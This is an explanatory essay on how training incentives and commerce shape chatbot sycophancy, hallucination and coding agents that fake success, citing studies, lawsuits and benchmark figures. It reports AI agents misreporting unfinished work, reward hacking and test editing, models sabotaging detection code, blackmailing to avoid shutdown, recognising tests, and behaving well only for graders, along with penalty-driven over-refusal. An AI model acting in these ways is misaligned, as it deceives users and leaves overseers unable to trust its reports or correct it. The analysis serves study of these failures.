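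Yet people preferred the chatbot that had this effect. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also rated it 8% higher for competence and reliability, and 9% higher for moral integrity. Part of the harm falls on people who never used the product, such as a friend who does not get an apology.

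The comparison may exaggerate people's taste for flattery, because most people would probably dislike the critical chatbot used as the alternative. In an earlier version of the paper, posted in 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they instructed that chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They had 500 people talk to unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots in random order, then choose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot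 were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether this preference fades as people notice that flattery does not help them. They assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot for three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot kept rating it more helpful than users of the other two rated theirs. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and a user would have little reason to blame the chatbot for it.

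Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The experiments support this conclusion for personal advice. However, participants did not pay for the chatbots, and 45% of those given a choice did not want the flattering one, so a company might be able to sell franker advice. Businesses may also want less flattery than individuals do. A company that uses a model to check contracts loses money when the model approves a mistake, so Anthropic, whose customers are mostly businesses, may gain less from flattery than OpenAI does.

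The April episode shows that users will object if the flattery is extreme. But restoring an older model did not remove milder flattery. For the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had sided with the person at fault, and the version they used dated from November 2024, months before the update that caused the scandal.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that only paying subscribers got the old model back.

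OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but software developers could still use it (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users revolted, partly because they found the newer model cold. In its announcement, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because people without a subscription could not choose it. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025 would be 500,000 people.

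The protests influenced later models. OpenAI said that users' feedback about warmth and conversational style had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Warmth is different from flattery, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a friendlier tone did not make flattering replies more persuasive. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that makes its models warmer because customers want it may therefore accidentally bring back some of the flattery.

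Personalization creates a similar problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of that agreement by about 7 percentage points. Because the messages were deliberately difficult, the result doesn't show how often models flatter people in ordinary conversations. But it suggests that correcting the reward would not be enough, since companies can reintroduce sycophancy after training through a feature that customers value. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse.

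### Lawsuits over delusions and self-harm

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since people already in distress may also turn to it for help. By November 2025 OpenAI had made the chatbot safer, and the Times asked whether this would hurt the company's growth in its investigation, reprinted by The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

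OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida sued in June 2026 and British Columbia in September. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their states' consumer protection laws. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Iowa also accuses ChatGPT of coaching people to commit suicide. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reported that prosecutors blamed a "reckless pursuit of profit".

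The states have to prove these claims. In its accounts of the April update, OpenAI describes an accident, not a plan to make people dependent. But the company chose to reward approval, and it released the update because users liked it. A court could find these decisions careless even if nobody intended the result.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails. It also told Levy that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The few who use it most may spend much longer. Parental controls and break reminders are patches, and they do nothing for an adult whose delusions the model encourages.

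OpenAI added that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This position suits OpenAI as a defendant, but a common rule would also keep users from leaving a franker chatbot for a more flattering one.

The possible cost is large. Levy reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to young people on its social media platforms. A settlement of that size would take a little over four months of OpenAI's revenue at its November pace of about $50 billion a year. OpenAI is already losing money. But far fewer states have sued it, and it may win or settle for much less.

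The gain from flattery is harder to estimate. Because subscribers pay a flat fee, longer conversations help OpenAI mainly if they lead people to keep their subscriptions or see more advertising. Suppose flattery adds 5% to revenue, or about $2.5 billion a year. An $18 billion settlement would cancel out about seven years' gain. But if the chance of such a settlement were one in four, the expected cost would be $4.5 billion, less than two years' gain. Both the 5% and the one in four are guesses, and modest changes to either could reverse the answer.

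OpenAI can also reduce its legal risk while keeping most of what it gains from flattery. The lawsuits concern delusions, self-harm, violence and dangerous advice, especially involving children. For these harms, the cost of lawsuits and bad publicity probably now outweighs what the company earns from the conversations that lead to them. But hardly anyone will sue because a chatbot took their side in an argument with a roommate. The company therefore has a strong reason to detect users in crisis and protect teenagers, but much less reason to stop flattering everyone else.

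Court orders might change this. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates, strengthen its protections for users, and pay penalties and damages. An order that covered how OpenAI rewards its models during training could reduce everyday flattery too. But if the order required only stronger protections, OpenAI might be able to comply by adding more patches.

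## Hallucination and the tests that reward guessing

Users may enjoy flattery, but hardly anyone wants a chatbot to make things up. When a model confidently states something plausible but false, researchers call it a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

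"Why Language Models Hallucinate," by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argues that models keep guessing because the tests on which AI companies compete reward it. If so, much of the remedy is to change how those tests award points, which would cost very little. But a company that stops its models from guessing before the tests change may fall in the rankings.

### Why models invent facts

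A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot predict one person's from other people's. But it has learned that a date comes after "was born on", so it supplies one.

Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, writing true statements and recognizing them. Suppose that half the statements in a set are true and half are random falsehoods, and that the model labels as true those to which it gives a high enough probability. The researchers prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on this sorting task, minus two corrections that are usually small. For birthdays that never appeared in its training data, the model can only guess, so it sorts half the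 statements wrongly. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so after the corrections, nearly every such birthday it gives will be false.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a rule of thumb that the share of facts appearing exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often a fact will be new to the model. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in its training data is true. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often.

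Hallucination is still avoidable in the finished product, because developers train a model further after pretraining and could teach it to say "I don't know" when it is unsure.

### Why a guess never loses

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Developers use these scores to choose their data, training methods and models, so they may end up selecting models that guess, even if nobody wants that.

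Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers. The test sets a confidence level *k* and charges *k*/(1 − *k*) points for each mistake. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*/(1 − *k*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*. If *k* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) At 60% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

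"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proposes that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could then guess freely when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short and often obscure factual questions. The last two rows of the table show OpenAI's figures with the proposed penalties applied.

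| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions if a mistake costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions if a mistake costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With any substantial penalty for wrong answers, it scores much lower than the newer model. Both models would have scored higher under these penalties by answering nothing.

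*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the research published in *Nature*, includes a similar comparison. With instructions to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. Without those instructions, GPT-5-mini had scored lower than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy came from abstaining, not from having less knowledge.

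In June 2025 the researchers surveyed ten popular benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (programming problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, but one that does not help the user gets only 3 or 4, so admitting ignorance could score lower than inventing something. Ten is a small sample, but Google and OpenAI both quote results from several of these tests when they release models.

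### Search, citations and disclaimers

The most common remedy is retrieval. The system searches the web or a company's files and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the model can answer from a document instead of from memory. This supplies the missing fact, which for many questions is all the user needs. But it does not change what the model does when the search finds nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess in that case. Retrieval also uses computing time on every question, so it is mostly a patch, though a good one.

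Developers can also make a model cite its sources, but the citations can be wrong too. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes research by the firm First Page Sage on several AI platforms. On the three that ranked lowest, a cited source was more likely to be wrong than the answer.

A disclaimer leaves the checking to the user, who may not do it. By June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 American court cases involving citations that AI had made up, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Voss reports that one court fined two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

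Nobody seems to depend on these patches for income, so there is little support here for the claim that someone needs the failure to continue. The developer usually pays for the searches and the customer for the checking, and both would be glad to stop paying. A developer that charges by the token also bills for the extra text that a search adds to the prompt. Some companies sell search tools for AI models, but customers would still want those tools if models never guessed, because a model's training data doesn't include later news.

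### Leaderboards and customers

OpenAI can penalize wrong answers in its own training without anyone's permission, but it cannot control on its own how the resulting model will look compared with its rivals' models.

Kalai and colleagues tested this with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers on SimpleQA from about 44% to 14%, but right answers also fell from 49% to 42%. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 lost between 3 and 13 percentage points of accuracy. A company that adopted the method would sell a more trustworthy product, but its headline score would be lower. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the method improved all four models' scores, whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

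Abstaining therefore has a safety tax, but much of it exists only because of how other groups score models. Changing a scoring rule costs far less than running a search for every question. But universities, startups and other groups run the leaderboards, and no developer can make them all change at once. OpenAI says that adding a separate hallucination test isn't enough while hundreds of other tests still penalize models for admitting uncertainty.

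This explanation suits OpenAI, since it spreads the blame across the whole field. OpenAI's own example also counts against the strongest version of the explanation, that leaderboards decide everything. The company released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy than the model before it.

Customers may be a harder problem, because people who hear "I don't know" too often might go to another chatbot. Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know* quotes Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, as saying that "fixing hallucinations would kill the product". Training on human ratings could also reinforce guessing, much as it reinforces flattery. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

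The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues the opposite, that there is an enormous market for a chatbot that does not make things up. Neither side offers sales figures, and they may have different customers in mind. As with flattery, businesses have more reason than individuals to avoid a confident mistake. Deloitte Australia had to refund part of the roughly AU$440,000 price of a government report after readers found invented references. Ordinary users would also probably hear "I don't know" less often than GPT-5-thinking-mini's 52% abstention rate on obscure questions suggests.

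The law could also make mistakes more expensive. According to Voss, a Munich court held Google directly liable in May 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries because the court regarded them as Google's own. If other courts follow, developers will pay damages for wrong answers but not for "I don't know", much as the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues want would deduct points only for wrong answers.

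### Whether training can teach a model to abstain

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a direct rebuttal to OpenAI, argues that hallucination comes from the architecture of language models. On this view, better incentives change how often models hallucinate, but removing the cause requires an added component that controls what the model may assert. The new scoring rule would then be closer to a patch.

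Experiments give each side some support. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with full reward for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. On one set of factual questions, the model then declined to answer 55.2%, and its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Changing the reward alone produced a large improvement, but the model was still wrong on most of the questions it answered.

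Penalizing wrong answers can also make a model refuse too often. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right, and training gives it 1 point for each right answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one. It averages −0.4 points per question if it answers everything and zero if it answers nothing, so training may push it to refuse everything before it has learned which questions it can answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that this often happens with fixed penalties. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a model can recover, but only extremely slowly. Modest rewards for abstaining may work better. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), they cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

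Telling a model about the penalty is not enough either. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, even though the scoring rule was included in the question. They answered too often because they overestimated their chances of being right. A new scoring rule would give developers a reason to correct this overconfidence, but they would still have to work out how to do it.

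It is also unclear how much hallucination the incentives explain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but does not separate them empirically. The *Nature* experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a particular remedy, but not how many hallucinations would disappear if every leaderboard changed its scoring.

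### Scores and hallucination rates in late 2026

Some tests now penalize wrong answers. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, which adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, and the best reached 13 out of 100. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that the firm has since added a test of recalling facts without guessing to its main index. The index averages ten tests, so a company can still rank well while doing poorly on that one. Anthropic also used a net score, subtracting a point for each mistake, in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. None of these changes required an industry-wide agreement,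 although Voss wrote in November 2026 that grading models on when they decline to answer was still not standard practice.

By about September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led AA-Omniscience with a score of 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, according to Artificial Analysis. But a model can raise this score by knowing more as well as by guessing less. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 43 means it got about 24% wrong and declined only about 9%. When it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one roughly three times out of four.

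Artificial Analysis reports this last figure separately as the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. In April 2026, the lowest rate on its list was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57% (Artificial Analysis). GPT-5.5 was also one of the models most likely to guess. In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quoted its hallucination rate as 86%.

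By November, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had brought the hallucination rate down to 4.2% on a revised version of the test. If it answered half the questions correctly, about 2% of all its responses would be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79% (Artificial Analysis). A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, scored 1% on the earlier version, presumably by declining most questions.

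Google DeepMind took another approach in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, which asks easy questions repeatedly and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, earned credit on 92.4% of the questions. When one right answer in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%. The stricter rule makes lucky guesses much less likely to earn credit. A model with a 50% chance of guessing right each time would get five in a row only about 3% of the time, assuming its attempts are independent. But as Rojas describes the scoring, a wrong answer is penalized no more than declining to answer, so a model still loses nothing by guessing.

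## Coding agents that fake success

Commercial pressure should be most likely to make companies fix root causes in coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision. The businesses that pay for these agents bear the loss when broken code is marked as finished. Yet agents still report work as finished when it isn't. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a user who gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to check and repair. It reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its own agent, Codex, sometimes claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including one to modify code that did not exist.

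### How training rewards cheating

Developers train coding agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, usually by running automated tests on the code, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. But code can pass the tests without working properly. A model can rewrite the tests or mark the hard ones to be skipped. It can also write a program that returns the right answers only for the inputs in the tests. And if the grader is a person or another model reading a summary, a confident report may score well even when the work is unfinished.

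Researchers call all of this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Flattery arises in much the same way when the score comes from users' approval.

The formula for how training amplifies flattery also applies here. Suppose that on a hard task, honest attempts pass 20% of the time, cheating attempts pass 90%, and the model starts out cheating in 1% of its attempts. Training of strength β multiplies the odds of cheating by *e*^(0.7β), where 0.7 is the difference between the two pass rates. At β = 7 the model cheats in 58% of its attempts, and at β = 10 it cheats in 92%.

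If the developer repairs the grader before training, so that cheating never passes, the difference becomes −0.2 and cheating dies out. Repairing it after training is slower. Cheating then starts at 92%, and reducing it to about 3% takes further training of strength 30.

A partial repair may not help at all. If caught cheating gets no credit, a monitor has to catch more than 78% of cheating attempts before honest attempts score better on average than cheating. On a harder task, where honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, it has to catch more than 94%. So cheating should be most common on the tasks that are hardest for the model.

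These numbers are invented, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports the reasoning. Beam's developers used how common each behavior was before reinforcement learning, and how much the reward function favored it, to predict how it would change during training. Across 318 training runs, changes to the reward function accurately predicted how far misbehavior fell. This suggests that a developer who fixes the reward function can expect the model to misbehave less.

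### What users found in 2026

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is the most detailed account by a user. It is based mostly on using Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for long, difficult projects. The models often stopped early, overstated what they had done and failed to mention problems.

In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. The old tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the author asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it had not. On some kinds of tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

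The author calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. Training may have rewarded models for skipping the parts they would visibly fail and not mentioning the omission. The account is based on one person's experience with unusually hard tasks, and the author expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming where a person is closely involved. Most customers may therefore have seen a milder version of the problem.

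Customers also complained. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. She concluded that the tool had become "lazy", cutting its reasoning short, avoiding responsibility and choosing the easiest action over the best one. According to Nolan, Anthropic attributed the decline to several programming problems, one of which came from trying to make the model less wordy.

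*Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?*, a newsletter by a technology executive, summarizes Anthropic's own review, which listed three changes. One of them, made on March 4, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the higher setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen and users gave up. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

The symptoms resembled reward hacking, but a product setting was at least part of the cause. Anthropic took about five weeks to restore the setting, which removed that cause. This is roughly what one would hope for from a company whose customers can leave. But Anthropic had changed the setting to please customers, who disliked waiting, and few customers could audit thousands of sessions to prove that something was wrong.

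Cost also contributes to the problem. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders tended to prefer longer answers, so models learned to write more. Longer answers cost more, so developers then rewarded brevity. If developers reward brevity too much, models quietly do less than the user asked.

### Instructions and reviewers

Users can try to patch the problem themselves, and the Redwood Research post describes a determined effort to do so. Written instructions to be thorough often had no effect. A checklist helped somewhat, but only when a separate program kept the agent running until it printed a statement that it had completed every step. Sometimes the agent printed the statement without completing the steps. It also cited time constraints that did not exist.

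A second AI reviewer caught more, although it sometimes accepted unfinished work as finished because of the first AI's write-up. In the worst cases, a combination of tailored measures resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another. With the newer Opus 4.6, the full checklist made results worse overall because the model wasted time on the steps. The author had to design a lighter version, as often happens with patches.

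Customers pay for these patches, partly through the extra tokens they use. A developer that charges by the token earns more when customers run a reviewer after every job, so in a narrow sense it profits from its model's unreliability. Nothing suggests that any company leaves the problem unfixed for this reason. The developer would also lose more than it gained if the customer switched to a rival, and some people had told the author that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

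### Repairing the grader

Developers can make cheating fail during training, for example by keeping tests where the model cannot edit them or adding hidden tests with different inputs. When these repairs work, they fix the root cause, because training stops rewarding cheating. But developers have to make them in every training environment, and some tasks have no reliable test.

Many developers instead add a monitor that reads the model's attempts and penalizes any cheating it finds. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In the earlier example, cheating earns no reward if the monitor catches it but still passes 90% of the time if it doesn't, so training favors cheating that the monitor misses.

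They propose using the monitor differently. Whenever it detects cheating, the training process stores what the model learns from that attempt in a separate set of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior), which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this prevented cheating, including cheating the monitor had not detected, and the models still learned the intended task. It would be a real fix if it worked at scale, but so far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

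Designing a good grader is difficult even for researchers who expect problems. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. With their first two reward schemes, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by including models that had no hidden bad behavior.

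Companies have not finished these repairs. According to the Redwood Research post, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model than Opus 4.6, reported a reward-hacking rate of about 20% on impossible tasks, even when the instructions clearly forbade it. Earlier models had similar rates. The author found this somewhat alarming because Anthropic was presumably trying to lower the rate.

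### Inoculation prompting

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, changes what a model learns from cheating. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheats, but it learns to treat cheating as permitted. Developers hope this will keep it from breaking rules more generally.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code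 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations but not in agentic tasks, where it acts on its own. Inoculation prompting, which here meant adding a single line to the prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable, worked better. It cut the misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time in training.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its products. The method costs almost nothing, and developers can use it without finding every flaw in every grader. But it mainly targets the wider misbehavior that cheating can cause, whereas a customer whose agent skips 69 files wants the agent to stop skipping files.

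Inoculation prompting may not remove all of that misbehavior either. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with an inoculation prompt looked fine on standard questions but misbehaved when a later prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when they trained on the model's own outputs or included its reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic trains.

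They found the same pattern after diluting bad training data with good data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. On standard questions, no more than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, 25% of them were misaligned. These experiments were small and artificial, and they did not use reinforcement learning. But as in Evan Hubinger's backdoor experiment, a developer could mistake a patch for a fix.

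### Whether competition improves alignment

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an American Enterprise Institute essay, that competition has made models safer because companies under pressure to release new models also need better ways to find and correct their faults. The main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one model puts another into realistic situations and tries to make it deceive, flatter or sabotage, and a third model scores the result. Misalignment scores for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fell substantially during 2025.

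*Alignment is not solved*, by Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes how models improved during 2025. Early that year, Leike was worried enough about models lying and cheating on tests to write an internal memo. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, scored as much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. By the end of the year, Leike was more optimistic than ever.

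Some of this progress came from changes to training. To stop behavior such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, Anthropic added examples of good behavior, new training prompts and new data for the reward model. The rate of such behavior fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there in later models. Anthropic also found that one dataset had been teaching Opus 4.5 to recognize tests. After removing it, the company had a model that was less aware of tests and less misaligned. These look like root-cause fixes, and a company facing competition made them within months.

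It is less clear that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart acknowledges that xAI, which competes in the same market, did not improve like the others, so competition alone does not seem enough. Leike credits deliberate work by alignment researchers. A company might pay for that work to win customers, because its staff believe in it, or because it expects regulation.

The audit scores also have limits. Leike has called the audit the first alignment metric that Anthropic can "hill-climb on", by repeatedly changing its models to improve the score. A measure used this way tends to become less informative, much as passing tests becomes a poor sign of working code. Rosu and Wang cite research showing that current auditors often create unrealistic situations and largely fail when researchers have deliberately trained a model to hide its behavior. Leike calls the audits "very imperfect" but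 says that users' impressions and other tests agree with their results.

Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also been better aligned, but argues that alignment has not improved fast enough to match the higher stakes.

The main reply to Rinehart is that companies remove the failures customers notice but leave the underlying tendency in place. The Redwood Research post makes a version of this argument. The author gives a 70% chance that the behavior it describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it will be almost gone. The author expects it to persist, though, in areas such as safety research, where even experts often disagree about whether work is good and customers cannot easily reward better work. Leike also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite spending much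 of 2025 on them.

### Models that try to please the grader

If companies removed only the failures people notice, a model might behave well when it expected a grader to reward good behavior and badly when it didn't. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking if it bases its behavior on what it thinks the grader rewards. A model might reward hack without being reward-seeking, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model might also behave perfectly as long as it thinks the grader rewards good behavior.

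The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that developed its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on different invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want tasks finished at any cost. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish without it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

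| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The right-hand column is the worrying one because the model seems to improve there. An auditor who tested only models that expected a reward for honesty would see broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and might report progress. But the gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A model can therefore break fewer promises in an audit while becoming more inclined to please graders.

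Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. In a test of coding style, this version followed the grader's supposed preferences much more than the original did, with the gap rising from 33 to 86 points. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, adds that the problem may be hard to train away, because training against bad behavior might change only the model's beliefs about what earns a reward.

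This supports the reply to Rinehart but does not prove it. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so they were not the product that customers used. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on how long or how broadly a developer trains the model.

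Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), which has coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, provides a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis.

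Suppose a developer trains a model equally on 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that fools one grader helps in only 0.1% of the training, so the model has little chance to learn it. Working out what each grader rewards could help in all of it. A developer that adds tasks to make its model more useful, or to dilute the effect of a few bad graders, might therefore reduce particular tricks but strengthen the model's general tendency to work out what graders reward. Nobody has shown how large this effect is in the models that companies sell.

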